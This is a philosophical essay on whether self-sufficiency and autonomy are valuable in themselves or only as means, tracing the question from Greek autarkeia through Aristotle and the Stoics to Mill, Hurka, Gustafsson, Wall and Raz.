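# Self-Sufficiency and Autonomy: Goods in Themselves or Means, and What Follows for Dependence on Technology

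## What the question asks

Autonomy, in ethics and political philosophy, means governing one's own life by one's own judgement, with real options to choose from. Self-sufficiency means having what one needs without relying on anything outside, whether for a person, a household or a country. Self-sufficiency is the older ideal for a human life, and several Greek and Roman schools admired the person who needs nothing. "Autonomy" first described Greek city-states that ruled themselves, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, writers did not apply it widely to persons until the European Enlightenment. Philosophers disagree about whether governing oneself, or meeting one's own needs, is worth having for its own sake, only for what it brings, or only on certain conditions. The disagreement matters for nearly everyone, because nearly everyone relies on power grids,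 networks and supply chains.

Two households live on the same road. One draws its water from a garden well with a hand pump that the family can repair, and the other gets its water from the mains. If the water is equally clean, both supplies take the same money and effort, and neither will ever fail, does the first household have anything worth having that the second lacks?

In this case the water company never fails, so the well gives no advantage as a backup. Anyone who still thinks the family with the well has something extra must think that supplying one's own water is worth something apart from the water.

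### Kinds of value

Ask someone why a well of one's own is a good thing, and then keep asking. It is good because water comes even when the mains burst. That is good because the family doesn't go thirsty, and that is good because thirst is painful and bad for the health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces its subject with the same line of questioning, applied to helping people in need. If each thing gets its goodness from the next, the chain has to end at something that just is good. (Not everyone grants this. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley held that nothing has intrinsic value, partly because we could never know that a thing had it. That seems too quick: a value that nobody can detect might still be there.)

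A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it brings about or makes likely. Neither kind of value depends on what people happen to prize. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton 2007) gives two examples. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered its powers, and a miser prizes money for its own sake although money is only useful. People who cherish their independence for its own sake could likewise be prizing something that is only useful, so their attitude doesn't show that independence is good in itself.

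A thing can also have conditional value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake only when some further condition holds. Immanuel Kant held that we want happiness as an end, but that it is good only when a good will accompanies it, so a scoundrel's happiness is not good. In the case of the well, someone might say that supplying one's own water is valuable for its own sake only if the family chose to do it. A family that pumps because the company refuses to lay a pipe to the house would then gain nothing from it except the water.

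In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that the usual opposition between "intrinsic" and "instrumental" runs together two separate contrasts. One is between valuing a thing as an end, for its own sake, and valuing it as a means to something else. The other is between a thing that has its goodness in itself and a thing that gets it from some other source. Someone can therefore value a thing as an end even though its goodness comes from elsewhere. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, whose goodness comes from its place in a life that includes cooking. Such luxurious instruments, Korsgaard writes, "are valued for their own sakes under the condition of their usefulness". Some people value their wells this way. They would not swap the well for a tap that did the same job, but if it went dry for good they wouldn't see much point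 in keeping it.

Langton accepts the general idea but adds that the contrast between ends and means leaves something out. A man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, neither as an end nor as an instrument for producing some effect. "Instrumental" should therefore cover only value that comes from effects.

This matters because self-sufficiency is a relation between a household and what lies outside it. If "intrinsic" meant "due to the thing's internal features alone", the definition would probably rule out self-sufficiency as an intrinsic good, whatever its merits. This report therefore uses "intrinsic value" and "good in itself" to mean value for its own sake, whatever its source, and treats conditional value as a special case of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value also keeps the traditional word, with a warning that doing so takes no side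 on whether such value rests on internal features only.

A thing can be good for a person without its being morally good that the person has it. The same entry gives the example of a villain's health, which is good for the villain, though one might reasonably deny that it is good that villains flourish. Claims that the well is good could mean either, but the more natural claim is that the family's own life goes better for having it.

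Lists of intrinsic goods don't settle the question. William Frankena's list, one of the most comprehensive proposed, includes freedom, security, cooperation, and "power and experiences of achievement", but not self-sufficiency. A list only records its compiler's judgments, though, and we need a way of making such judgments.

### Two tests

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed the isolation test, which asks whether a universe containing only the thing in question would be good. The test can also compare two things. As Darwall (2003) sets it out in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*, A is better than B if it would be better for A to exist quite alone than for B to exist quite alone. The test is meant to exclude consequences, since a thing that exists alone can't be a means to anything else.

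Moore applied the test to a universe in which a single person eternally enjoys beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, all of it unreal. He judged that universe much worse than one in which the scenery and the people exist as the person believes they do. The illusion is permanent, so the false belief never leads to disappointment. If Moore's judgement is right, true belief adds value of its own to the whole.

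The test doesn't work on the example of the well. In a universe containing only one household and its well, there is nothing outside for the household to depend on, so it is self-sufficient by default. A universe containing the other household must also contain a water company, with reservoirs, engineers and probably some other customers, and all those people make that universe better or worse in their own right. Our reactions to the two universes therefore won't be reactions to self-sufficiency.

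According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), the whole point of Moore's test is to exclude facts about a thing's relations to other things. Moore thought this harmless because he held that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal features. Others disagree, including Kagan (1998), who argues in *Rethinking intrinsic value* that a thing's value for its own sake may rest partly on its relations, and sometimes even on its usefulness. One of his examples is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Moore's test would miss any value the pen has because of that history, since it considers the pen alone in an empty universe.

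Darwall instead objects that the isolation test treats every judgement of intrinsic value as a judgement about what ought to exist. But caring about a friend for her own sake is not the same as thinking that the world ought to contain her. If she faces a miserable decline, someone who loves her may not want her life to go on. Autonomy may call for respect in something like the way a person does. If so, asking how good a universe would be with some autonomy in it is the wrong question.

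The other common test compares two cases that differ in only one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the best-known example, a pair of cases that James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels expected readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. He concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that if ordinary killings are worse, something else about them must make them so.

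The two households are a pair of this kind, and the test suits them much better than isolation does because it leaves the rest of the world in place. It still has two weaknesses. The first is that pairs rarely differ in just one respect. Scott Hill pointed out that Jones could have either killed the boy or let him die, whereas Smith never had the option of merely letting him die. Hill then imagined a third man who finds the boy drowning and chooses to kill him anyway, and judged that he behaves worse than either of the others. The households have hidden differences too. The family with the well presumably knows how to mend a pump and perhaps takes pride in it. The second, more serious weakness is that readers will struggle to believe that neither supply will ever fail. A reader who feels that the well is better may simply be worrying about burst pipes, whatever the example stipulates.

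The second weakness would remain even if the pair were perfectly matched. Shelly Kagan argued that the test relies on the assumption that a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference everywhere, as if each feature of a situation added a fixed amount to a total. Frances Kamm also holds that a property can behave differently in different contexts. Perhaps owning a well adds nothing when the water company is certain to deliver, but adds a good deal when the company could cut off a customer on a whim. Philosophers call exposure to that sort of power domination. So if the two households seem equally well off, this is decent evidence that self-sufficiency in water adds nothing *in that case*, and much weaker evidence that it never does. If the household with the well still seems better off after every effort to match the two in other respects, that is evidence of intrinsic or conditional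 value, though only as far as one trusts the matching.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

- **Autonomy** is governing one's own life by one's own judgement, with real options. A woman who thinks it over and picks the mains, because she would rather spend her Saturdays at the piano than at the pump, is autonomous, though she depends on the company for every glass.
- **Self-sufficiency** is having what one needs without relying on what lies outside. The household with the well has it for water and, unless it also grows its own food, not for much else.
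- **Self-reliance** is carrying out one's own decision or task instead of leaving it to another person or a machine. The piano player is self-reliant when she mends her own dripping tap.
- **Freedom from interference** is the absence of anyone stopping you. A family has it, as far as water goes, if nobody forbids them to sink a well.

Each of these can exist without the others. A father who won't let the water company's pipe cross his land keeps his household self-sufficient in water but takes a choice away from everyone else in it. Freedom and autonomy are closer to each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes them. Freedom concerns whether one can act on one's desires, and autonomy concerns whether those desires are one's own. Addicted smokers are the standard example. Nobody forces them to smoke, and they may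 run the rest of their lives well, but some of them can't control their smoking.

Theorists disagree about whether the definition of autonomy should include "real options". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think that a person isn't autonomous unless outside circumstances let her live by her own judgement. Others think that inner capacities are enough, so a person who has them is autonomous even if she has no decent options. The broader definition, which includes options, is more useful here because technology mostly affects people's options.

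Dependence, finally, is needing a person, thing or system for something that matters, when it would be hard to replace or do without. The household on the mains depends on a complex technological system: a large network of equipment, organisations and experts that no single user can run, repair or fully understand. A mechanical watch has many parts but isn't complex in this sense, because one watchmaker can take it apart and put it back together. A water supply needs reservoirs, treatment works, laboratories, and chemicals and electricity from different firms, and most of the people who keep it going know only their own part of it. People can come to depend on such a system without noticing. If the family with the well replaces its hand pump with an electric one, its water then depends on the power grid.

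### Why the answer matters

Suppose the family fills in its well and joins the mains. If the well was only a means, and the mains serve all the same purposes at least as well, the family has lost nothing and has nothing to regret. Those purposes may include more than supplying water. If pumping was also the grandfather's exercise, for example, the mains don't replace that. But if supplying their own water was good in itself, the family has lost something, even if joining the mains was plainly the right decision.

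A loss of that kind gives the family a reason to look for an arrangement that keeps part of what they had, such as leaving the old pump in working order. The same applies to larger exchanges. Imagine a service that made all of a person's financial decisions, and made them better than she would. The service is simply an improvement if deciding for oneself is only a means to good decisions. But if deciding for oneself is also good in itself, she has lost something, and it makes sense to ask whether she could have had most of the benefit while giving up less.

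Calling something intrinsically valuable explains why it is valuable, but leaves open how valuable it is. The pleasure of eating a biscuit is good in itself, if any pleasure is, yet anyone with blood poisoning would choose penicillin over it, though penicillin is only a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value interprets Kant's statement that rational beings have a worth "above all price" as a claim about how we ought to treat them, not about how much value a state of affairs contains, although it sounds like a claim about amount. A family whose well is contaminated with arsenic should join the mains that week, even if its self-sufficiency is good in itself. More generally, someone can hold that a household's self-sufficiency is good in itself and still think that it should usually give way to health, money or a free Saturday.

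## Self-sufficiency in Greek and Roman ethics

Greek writers called self-sufficiency *autarkeia* and applied the word to gods, cities, people and happiness. It joins *autos*, "self", to a verb that meant "ward off" or "protect" in Homer and later came to mean "be enough". *Ancient Debates on Autarkeia and Our Global Impasse* (Bosman, 2015) traces the ideal to the hardship of early Greece, where a household that could feed and defend itself had done well. By the fourth century BC, nearly everyone who wrote about self-sufficiency, for a person or a city, thought it one of the best things to have, but they disagreed about what it involved and whether it was worth wanting for its own sake.

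### Needing less and having more

Eric Brown, in *Aristotle on the Choice of Lives*, points out that the "self" in *autarkeia* (self-sufficiency) suggests independence, while the "enough" suggests plenty. A person can therefore become more self-sufficient by cutting down his needs until he can meet them all alone, or by acquiring a great deal, with other people's help if necessary. Bosman calls the results "frugal autarkeia" and "autarkeia-by-affluence".

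Thucydides, the historian of the long war between Athens and Sparta, uses the word both ways. The Corinthians, who are quarrelling with Corcyra (modern Corfu), call its people self-sufficient as a criticism, because they keep clear of alliances. A couple of years later Pericles, speaking at the funeral of the first Athenian war dead, praises Athens as the most self-sufficient of cities in war and peace. Athens had an empire and lived partly on what came in by sea, so he must have meant that it had everything, not that it managed without outsiders. He also calls each individual Athenian self-sufficient, by which Bosman thinks he means able to cope with whatever turns up. The city's own self-sufficiency depended on shipping, and after the Spartans destroyed the Athenian fleet in 405 BC, they starved Athens into surrender.

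Philosophers who admired frugality mostly defended it by its results. Xenophon, who knew Socrates, describes an argument between him and the sophist Antiphon, a professional teacher. Antiphon tells Socrates that a slave would run away from a master who kept him as Socrates keeps himself, barefoot, on the worst food, in the same wretched cloak all year. He adds that money makes life freer and sweeter. Socrates answers that he is the freer of the two, because a teacher who takes fees has to talk to whoever pays them. He says he enjoys his plain food as much as Antiphon enjoys his dinners, and asks which of them would cope better in a siege. Socrates defends self-sufficiency as a means to freedom and endurance, and Bosman concludes that he did not value it for itself.

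One remark in the same speech is harder to classify. Socrates says that needing nothing is divine and that needing as little as possible is closest to the divine, which is *kratiston*. The word can mean "strongest" or "best". Bosman translates it as "most powerful", which makes needing little useful again, as a kind of strength. If Socrates meant "best", he was praising needing little as good in itself.

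Diogenes of Sinope was the most famous of the Cynics, philosophers who lived in deliberate poverty. According to one story, he threw away his wooden cup after seeing a boy drink from his hands. When his slave Manes ran off, Diogenes said it would be absurd if Manes could live without Diogenes but Diogenes could not live without Manes. For the early Cynics too, as Bosman reads them, self-sufficiency was a means, a defence against bad luck, since a man who owns almost nothing has little to lose. But Diogenes begged for his food, so he still depended on the people who grew it. According to Bosman, a later Cynic, Peregrinus, observed that even a follower of Diogenes needs a leather-cutter, a woodcutter and a weaver to supply his poor man's outfit.

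Epicurus, who taught in Athens a generation after Diogenes, separated self-sufficiency from poverty. In the *Letter to Menoeceus* he calls it a great good. Its purpose, in the translation Lesley Brown (2022) gives in *Self-sufficiency in Aristotle*, is to make sure that "little will be sufficient for us" when there isn't much to be had, not to make us always live on little. A person who could be content with less may be self-sufficient even at a banquet. Epicurus adds that the people who enjoy luxury most are the ones who need it least. He held that only pleasure is good for its own sake, so by "great good" he must mean a very useful one. An Epicurean household could use mains water without giving up any self-sufficiency, provided it could put up with carrying buckets if the mains failed.

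### Nobody makes his own plough

It is hard to become self-sufficient by having more, because nobody can make everything. In Herodotus' history, the Athenian statesman Solon tells the rich King Croesus that no human being is self-sufficient, just as no country produces all that it needs, and that each has some things but lacks others.

The sophist Hippias of Elis may have disagreed. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates recalls that Hippias once came to Olympia in splendid clothes and had made everything he wore, including his sandals and ring. Some later ancient writers report that his goal in life was self-sufficiency. He is the only one of these figures who comes close to recommending that people produce everything for themselves, but the evidence that he meant to recommend it is weak. Most of what survives about him comes from Plato, who was making fun of him.

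In Book 2 of the *Republic*, Plato gives up on self-sufficiency, first for a person and then, in the strict sense, for a city. Socrates and his companions imagine a city from its beginnings and say that its real creator "will be our needs", since people settle together because none of them is self-sufficient. They start with a farmer, a builder and a weaver, then add carpenters and smiths because the farmer won't make his own plough if it is to be a good one. They agree that finding a site that needs no imports is "well-nigh impossible", so they add merchants, and then more farmers and craftsmen to produce goods for the merchants to trade.

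### Aristotle's test

Aristotle agrees that individuals can't supply themselves, but he gives self-sufficiency a quite different role from the one it has for the Cynics or Epicurus. In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he is looking for the highest good, which everyone calls *eudaimonia*. The word is usually translated as "happiness", but he means a life that goes well as a whole, not a cheerful mood. The highest good must be complete, which means that we want it only for its own sake. It must also be self-sufficient, which he defines as what "on its own makes a life desirable and lacking nothing".

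He adds at once that he doesn't mean what is enough for someone living alone. The reckoning includes parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens, because human beings are by nature social. (He sees that this could go on for ever, through ancestors and descendants and the friends of friends, and he puts the problem off to another occasion.)

Aristotle objects that a life of honour is not the best life, because honour depends more on the people who give it than on the person who gets it. Gasser-Wingate explains in *Aristotle on Self-Sufficiency, External Goods, and Contemplation* that this dependence is a problem because happiness is supposed to make a life good on its own, whereas pursuing honour is not enough unless other people grant it.

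In Book 1, Aristotle uses self-sufficiency as a test that the best life must pass. This doesn't show that he thought self-sufficiency good in itself, because a feature can help us identify the best life without being something we seek for its own sake.

In the *Politics*, Aristotle describes households that form to meet daily needs, villages that form to meet more than daily needs, and finally the city, which reaches the limit of self-sufficiency. The city, he says, "comes to be for the sake of living" but exists for the sake of living well. He then calls self-sufficiency both the end and the best, which makes it sound like a goal, although one that belongs to people living together. He says that anyone who needs no city is either a beast or a god.

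Villages already supply more than everyday goods, and Aristotle doesn't say directly what a city adds. Eric Brown answers that a city has public institutions, above all courts, in which people work out what is just and unjust, and that a human being benefits only by taking part in them. If that is right, a man who lives comfortably on his own estate and never sits on a jury still lacks something. Brown's reading goes a little beyond the text, but it explains why Aristotle thought that speech makes us more political than bees.

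Aristotle says in the *Politics* that everyone would praise the most self-sufficient territory for a city, meaning land that bears every kind of crop. That is as close as he comes to modern economic autarky, and he soon allows that a city must import what it lacks. He also thinks a city can have too many people. A huge population may supply itself with necessities more easily, but its citizens can't know one another well enough to judge lawsuits or share out offices, and no herald could be heard by all of them.

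### Contemplation and other people

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle applies the test of self-sufficiency again and argues that the best activity is contemplation, by which he means thinking about the highest things one understands, with no further purpose. One of his reasons is that contemplation is the most self-sufficient activity. Just, brave and temperate people need others in order to exercise their virtues, but the wise can contemplate alone, though they may do it better with colleagues. Generous people also need money to be generous with, whereas possessions may even get in the way of contemplation. Aristotle grants that a philosopher still has a body and needs food, health and moderate means.

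In Book 1 a self-sufficient life had family and fellow citizens in it. Now an activity seems to lose marks for needing people at all. Eric Brown argues that Aristotle has switched from one concept of self-sufficiency to another. A person has what Brown calls solitary self-sufficiency with regard to some set of needs when three things are true:

- She is able to get what she needs. (She can work the pump.)
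- She needs nothing in such a quantity that she would have to have help. (She wants a few buckets a day, not enough to water ten fields.)
- She needs nothing that by its nature involves other people, as friendship and political office do.

In one sense, a self-sufficient person could manage without her neighbours' help, though she may have neighbours and like them. Political self-sufficiency also means lacking nothing, but it belongs to a member of a community, whose needs include friends, a public life and more goods than one person could get alone. Brown finds it in Aristotle's portrait of the great-souled man, who is rich enough to own beautiful things that bring in no profit. Aristotle says such possessions suit a self-sufficient man.

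The active citizen is more self-sufficient than the philosopher by the political standard, but less so by the solitary one. In the abstract of *Aristotle on the choice of lives*, Brown (2009) calls these two kinds of self-sufficiency incompatible. If he is right, Aristotle can't settle which life is best by asking which is more self-sufficient, because the answer depends on which kind he means, and he would need some other reason for choosing between them.

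Other scholars think that Aristotle used "self-sufficient" in the same sense throughout. Lesley Brown summarizes Heinaman's *Eudaimonia and Self-sufficiency in the Nicomachean Ethics* (1988) as holding that a self-sufficient thing needs nothing outside itself to exist and is a means to nothing else. Contemplation comes close, since nothing results from it apart from the contemplating. But no human activity could strictly qualify, because even a person who contemplates needs food. Aristotle acknowledges this when he says that "our nature is not self-sufficient for the purpose of contemplation". An account that gives the term a single sense therefore has to allow for degrees of self-sufficiency.

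On Gasser-Wingate's reading of Aristotle, an activity is self-sufficient to the extent that its success depends on the person doing it, and not on luck or outside help. Success at dice doesn't depend on the player's wisdom at all. A navigator's success depends partly on skill, but a storm can sink even the best navigator. A lyre player has more control. Aristotle also distinguishes things that make an activity possible from things that only make it go better. A weaver can't weave without wool, but can weave without a shuttle, only less well. Everyone needs food and a decent upbringing to do anything worthwhile. Beyond these, good comrades and a worthy enemy greatly improve a courageous act, while colleagues improve contemplation only slightly.

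This account also fits Book 10 better. Aristotle reviews the features of happiness he listed in Book 1 (it is active, continuous, pleasant and so on) and says that his conclusion agrees with what he said before. That would be misleading if one item on the list had changed its meaning in between. But Brown's puzzle remains in another form. Someone choosing between a public life and a quiet one still has to decide how much it matters that a life should need few people. Showing that Aristotle used the word consistently doesn't show that he was right to count independence of others in favour of a life.

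Gasser-Wingate sees a version of this difficulty in explaining why independence should make a life better. Aristotle calls even beasts self-sufficient, and a hermit with simple pleasures depends on very little, but Aristotle would not call either life worth choosing. One possible answer, according to Gasser-Wingate, is that Aristotle valued independent achievement and thought that doing what is best in human life is better still when we do it ourselves. Aristotle never says this directly, though he does think that achieving happiness by our own efforts is part of what makes it admirable.

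If that answer is right, self-sufficiency has conditional value. It adds something for its own sake to an activity already worth doing, but nothing to the life of an ox. This is probably the nearest Aristotle comes to treating self-sufficiency as good in itself, and it wouldn't help the family with the well much, because he would have put fetching water among the necessities people have to see to before they can live well.

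### Would a person who needs nothing love anyone?

Plato raises a more troubling problem in the *Lysis*, a short dialogue about friendship. Socrates suggests that good people are sufficient for themselves insofar as they are good. In that case they need nothing, which means they won't be fond of anything and therefore won't love anything. Two good people could then never be friends, since they wouldn't miss each other when apart or have any use for each other when together.

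The argument assumes that a good person needs nothing and that we love only what we need. Aristotle attacks the first assumption. In Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he takes up the saying "when fortune is kind, what need of friends?" and agrees with part of it. A happy person does not need friends who are merely useful, and has little need of friends who are merely amusing. But Aristotle thinks nobody would choose to have the whole world if it meant being alone, and that any activity is easier to keep up in company. We can also observe our neighbours better than ourselves, so a good person who takes pleasure in good actions will want good friends whose actions she can watch.

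That last argument has divided commentators, because it can seem to make the friend a sort of mirror. Kim (2021), in *Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics ix 9 on Why the Happy Person Needs Friends*, accepts this. He argues that the happy person needs friends instrumentally, for a kind of self-contemplation that she can't manage alone. Most commentators have wanted Aristotle to say that we should have friends for their own sake. Kim replies that this makes the chapter pointless, because Aristotle could have said in a sentence that friends are worth having, but he produces some of the most complicated arguments in the book. Aristotle also says elsewhere that we value our friends for their own sake. Kim sees no conflict, since we value virtue both for its own sake and instrumentally too. That seems right, since someone may need her husband in order to be happy without loving him as a means to happiness.

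Aristotle replies to the *Lysis* most directly in the *Eudemian Ethics*. He considers the argument that God has no friends because he lacks nothing, so the happiest human being, who is most like God, will need friends least. Aristotle answers that the same reasoning would prove that a virtuous man doesn't think about anything, since God is too great to think of anything except himself. The comparison fails because our well-being involves something other than ourselves, while God is his own well-being. Becoming self-sufficient in the way a god is would therefore not improve a human life.

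Aristotle may not have fully accepted that a self-sufficient life can include friends. Hitz (2011), in *Aristotle on Self-Knowledge and Friendship*, argues that the friend's role is to share in an activity, so that good friends become part of what one does rather than an external resource. On that reading, a life with friends can still be self-sufficient. But Hitz also finds no evidence that Aristotle gave up the view that we need friends because of human failings. In that case the very best contemplators would need them less, which is close to the argument in Plato's *Lysis* that good people, being self-sufficient, don't need friends.

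Plato gives self-sufficiency even more weight. In Book 3 of the *Republic*, Socrates says that the good man is the most self-sufficient in living well and needs others least, so he will find it less terrible than others do to lose a son, a brother or money.

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC and later flourished in Rome, held that virtue is enough for happiness. Cole (1988), in *Autarkeia in Aristotle*, notes that self-sufficiency held a central place among the states of mind they prized, alongside freedom from disturbance. In effect they applied Aristotle's test more strictly. Virtue could not make life complete on its own if happiness also depended on health, children or a quiet old age, so they concluded that happiness did not depend on them. Aristotle had thought it obvious that Priam, the king of Troy who lived to see his city and his sons destroyed, was not happy,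 however well he bore it. The Stoics rejected that view, which most people share, and held that no loss could take away the wise man's happiness.

The Roman Stoic Seneca, in the ninth of his *Letters to Lucilius*, explains how such a man can have friends. Epicurus had criticised philosophers who said that the wise man is self-sufficient and so doesn't need friendship. Seneca replies that the Stoic wise man wants friends, neighbours and companions, and is self-sufficient only in the sense that he can do without them. A man who loses a hand will make do with the other, but he would rather have both. Seneca thus rejects the other assumption in the *Lysis*, that we love only what we need. Epicurus had said that a wise man should have a friend to sit by him when he is ill, but Seneca says he should have one so that he can sit by the friend's sickbed.

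This is a good answer to Plato's question, and it also shows why someone might think that a person with no needs would make a better friend than a needy one. Seneca then weakens it slightly by saying that a wise man who loses a friend can make another, as the sculptor Phidias could replace a lost statue. People who have lost a friend do not usually feel that the friend can be replaced. Seneca does insist that his wise man feels the loss, unlike the wise man of some rival schools, who feels nothing. So the Stoic grieves and remains happy, and whether he can do both depends on whether happiness can consist in virtue alone.

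Seneca also limits the wise man's self-sufficiency to living happily, for which he needs only a sound and upright mind. Merely to live, he needs many things. Seneca explains this with a distinction between needing and lacking, borrowed from the earlier Stoic Chrysippus. The wise man needs hands, eyes and many things for daily use, yet he lacks nothing. The fool needs nothing, because he doesn't know how to use anything, yet he lacks everything. Seneca never suggests that the wise man should make everyday things for himself.

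## Autonomy as good in itself

Seneca's wise man could be happy in a prison cell, but the English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that people need room to live in their own way. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he says that if a man has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of laying out his life is the best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself. Mill never uses the word "autonomy" in the book, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but readers generally take self-determination to be his subject.

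Mill gives several reasons to value autonomy, and not all of them make it good in itself. One is that people differ. A man can't get boots that fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and Mill doubts that it is any easier to fit him with a life. Another is that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. Both reasons value choosing for its results, and a good enough adviser would make the first redundant. But Mill also imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, try lawsuits and even say prayers, and he thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange ordinary men and women for them. He grants that someone could lead a man along a good path without his ever choosing anything, but asks "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?", which good results alone wouldn't settle.

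The chapter's title calls individuality "one of the elements of well-being", which suggests that it is part of a good life, not only a means to one. Yet Mill was a utilitarian, and he said elsewhere that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. His theory of "higher pleasures" may reconcile these claims. As Thomas Hurka explains it in *Value Theory* (2014), Mill held that reading poetry has no value unless the reader enjoys it, but that enjoyed poetry is better than an equally enjoyed game of pushpin. Running one's own life could add value in the same way, but only for people who enjoy it, which would exclude those who find it a strain.

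### One option or ten

Hurka's own argument, in "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987), does not rely on the proviso. It rests on an ideal of agency. Johan Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, sets it out roughly as follows. To be an agent is to make an impact on the world and determine facts about it, and doing this to a greater extent is good in itself. Someone who picks one option out of several determines more facts than someone who had only one, because she also settles that the other options don't happen. Her choice therefore has value even if both end up with the same thing.

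Suppose that Rosa and Clara both become nurses, work equally hard and like the job equally well. Rosa chose nursing as the best of ten trades open to her in her town, while the hospital was the only employer in Clara's. Rosa was able, in Hurka's words, "to say no nine times", so she is responsible for ten facts, namely that she is a nurse and that she does not work in any of the other nine trades. Clara doesn't work in those trades either, but only because her town didn't offer them, so she is responsible for at most one fact, that she is a nurse. Perhaps she is not fully responsible even for that, since she couldn't have turned nursing down.

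This doesn't show that Rosa's career is much more valuable than Clara's. It also assumes that determining facts is good in itself, which is questionable because vandals determine many facts too.

Gustafsson objects that the argument makes far too many options valuable. Suppose an employer tells a worker that she may keep her present salary or take any lower one. Nobody presses her to accept less, and she ignores the offer. She can now say no to a great many salaries, but it is hard to believe that this has done her any good. Hurka had considered the worry that trivial options, meaning those that don't concern goals that structure days or years of a person's life, seem to add nothing. But a large salary cut would affect her life for years, so it isn't trivial in that sense.

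The obvious repair is to count only options that a reasonable person might prefer. Turning down a pay cut takes no judgement, whereas a woman who turns down a bakery for a hospital has to decide what she cares about. Gustafsson argues that even this modest claim leads to a contradiction. He borrows an example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which a dentist can perform an operation in three ways. The first hurts but has no side effects, the second is painless but has side effects, and the third is painless and has no side effects. Reasonable patients may differ over the first two, but every reasonable patient would prefer the third to either. Now compare what different patients are offered:

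1. A patient who can choose between the painful operation and the one with side effects has more valuable freedom of choice than a patient who must have the painful one. This is the claim that choosing among reasonable options is good in itself.
2. Adding the third operation to those two takes nothing away, so a patient with all three has freedom of choice at least as valuable as a patient with two.
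3. A patient with all three has no more valuable freedom of choice than a patient who simply gets the third, because the other two operations are like the pay cuts. Nor is it less valuable, since extra options take nothing away. So the two are equal.
4. It follows that a patient who simply gets the third operation has more valuable freedom of choice than a patient who simply gets the painful one. But neither of them has any choice at all.

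Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. He gives up the premise in step 1, since only that premise includes the claim that some sets of options offer more valuable freedom than others.

Sugden and Peter Jones had proved a similar theorem and attributed the contradiction to an ambiguity. We might value having options because they can satisfy many reasonable preferences, or because they call for a significant act of choice. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns when we ask about the overall value of freedom of choice, which combines the two. But a defender of autonomy can say that only the significant act of choice matters. Step 2 is then false, because once the third operation is available, the patient no longer has to decide whether she minds pain more than side effects.

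Rejecting step 2 implies that it is sometimes better not to offer people the best option. Gustafsson asks us to imagine that the best option is only slightly better, for everyone, than whichever of the others they would have picked. If the lost choice had any real value, it would outweigh that small gain in some cases. Withholding the best option sounds silly when the choice is about teeth. It sounds less silly when the choice is about a career, if the alternative is a world in which one career is slightly better for everybody and nobody ever has to ask what she wants to do with her life. This suggests that if choosing has any value, the value lies in how a person runs her life, and single decisions have little of it.

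### A life on one's own terms

Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, takes this view of autonomy. Few people set out to be autonomous. They pursue music or farming or a family, and they are autonomous if they pursue these things in certain ways and under the right conditions. Wall therefore calls the value of autonomy "adverbial". Just as nobody can be careful without doing something carefully, nobody can be autonomous except in the course of pursuing something else. Wall starts from four assumptions, which the paper states openly and does not argue for:

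- Autonomy is part of a person's well-being, so her life goes better *for her* if she has it.
- It is good for her whether or not she values it, and it is one such good among others, such as knowledge and achievement.
- It belongs to a whole life, or a large stretch of one.
- The worthwhile things people might pursue can't always be ranked against each other.

Wall and Hurka disagree about the first assumption. In *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, Hurka (2021) denies that "good for" names a useful value concept distinct from plain goodness. On his view, Rosa's nine noes are simply good, and there is no further question about whether they are good for her.

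The second assumption is the boldest, and Andrew Sneddon tries to defend something like it in his book *Autonomy* (2013). He imagines Jenny, who wants someone else to run her life. He argues that she must at least value that person's ability to run things, so even she values autonomy. Cohen replies in *Review of Andrew Sneddon's Autonomy* that Jenny might agree that somebody has to be autonomous and be glad it isn't her. That seems right, since we value steady hands in a surgeon without feeling that we need them ourselves. So the claim that Jenny is missing something has to rest on our judgements about lives like hers.

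The last assumption explains why choosing might matter even to someone with perfect advice. The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought that there was no single correct ranking of valuable things and no single best mixture of them. If there were one best life for each person, choosing would be a matter of finding it, and an expert might find it faster. But for someone equally suited to the cello and to medicine, neither is better, so even a perfect adviser couldn't tell her which to choose. Her choice gives her life its particular shape, and Nozick held that this shape is valuable too. In the dental example, the third operation is best for everyone, so there is no choice of this sort to make.

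Autonomy requires real options, an argument that comes mainly from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz describes the autonomous person as part author of her own life, and Colburn quotes his phrase for autonomy, an "ideal of self-creation". Raz held that such a person needs certain mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He illustrates the last condition with two stories. In one, a man falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life, with enough food to keep him alive. He can decide little more than whether to eat now or a little later, and whether to scratch his left ear. In the other, a woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Survival takes all her strength and ingenuity, and she has no time to think about anything but escape.

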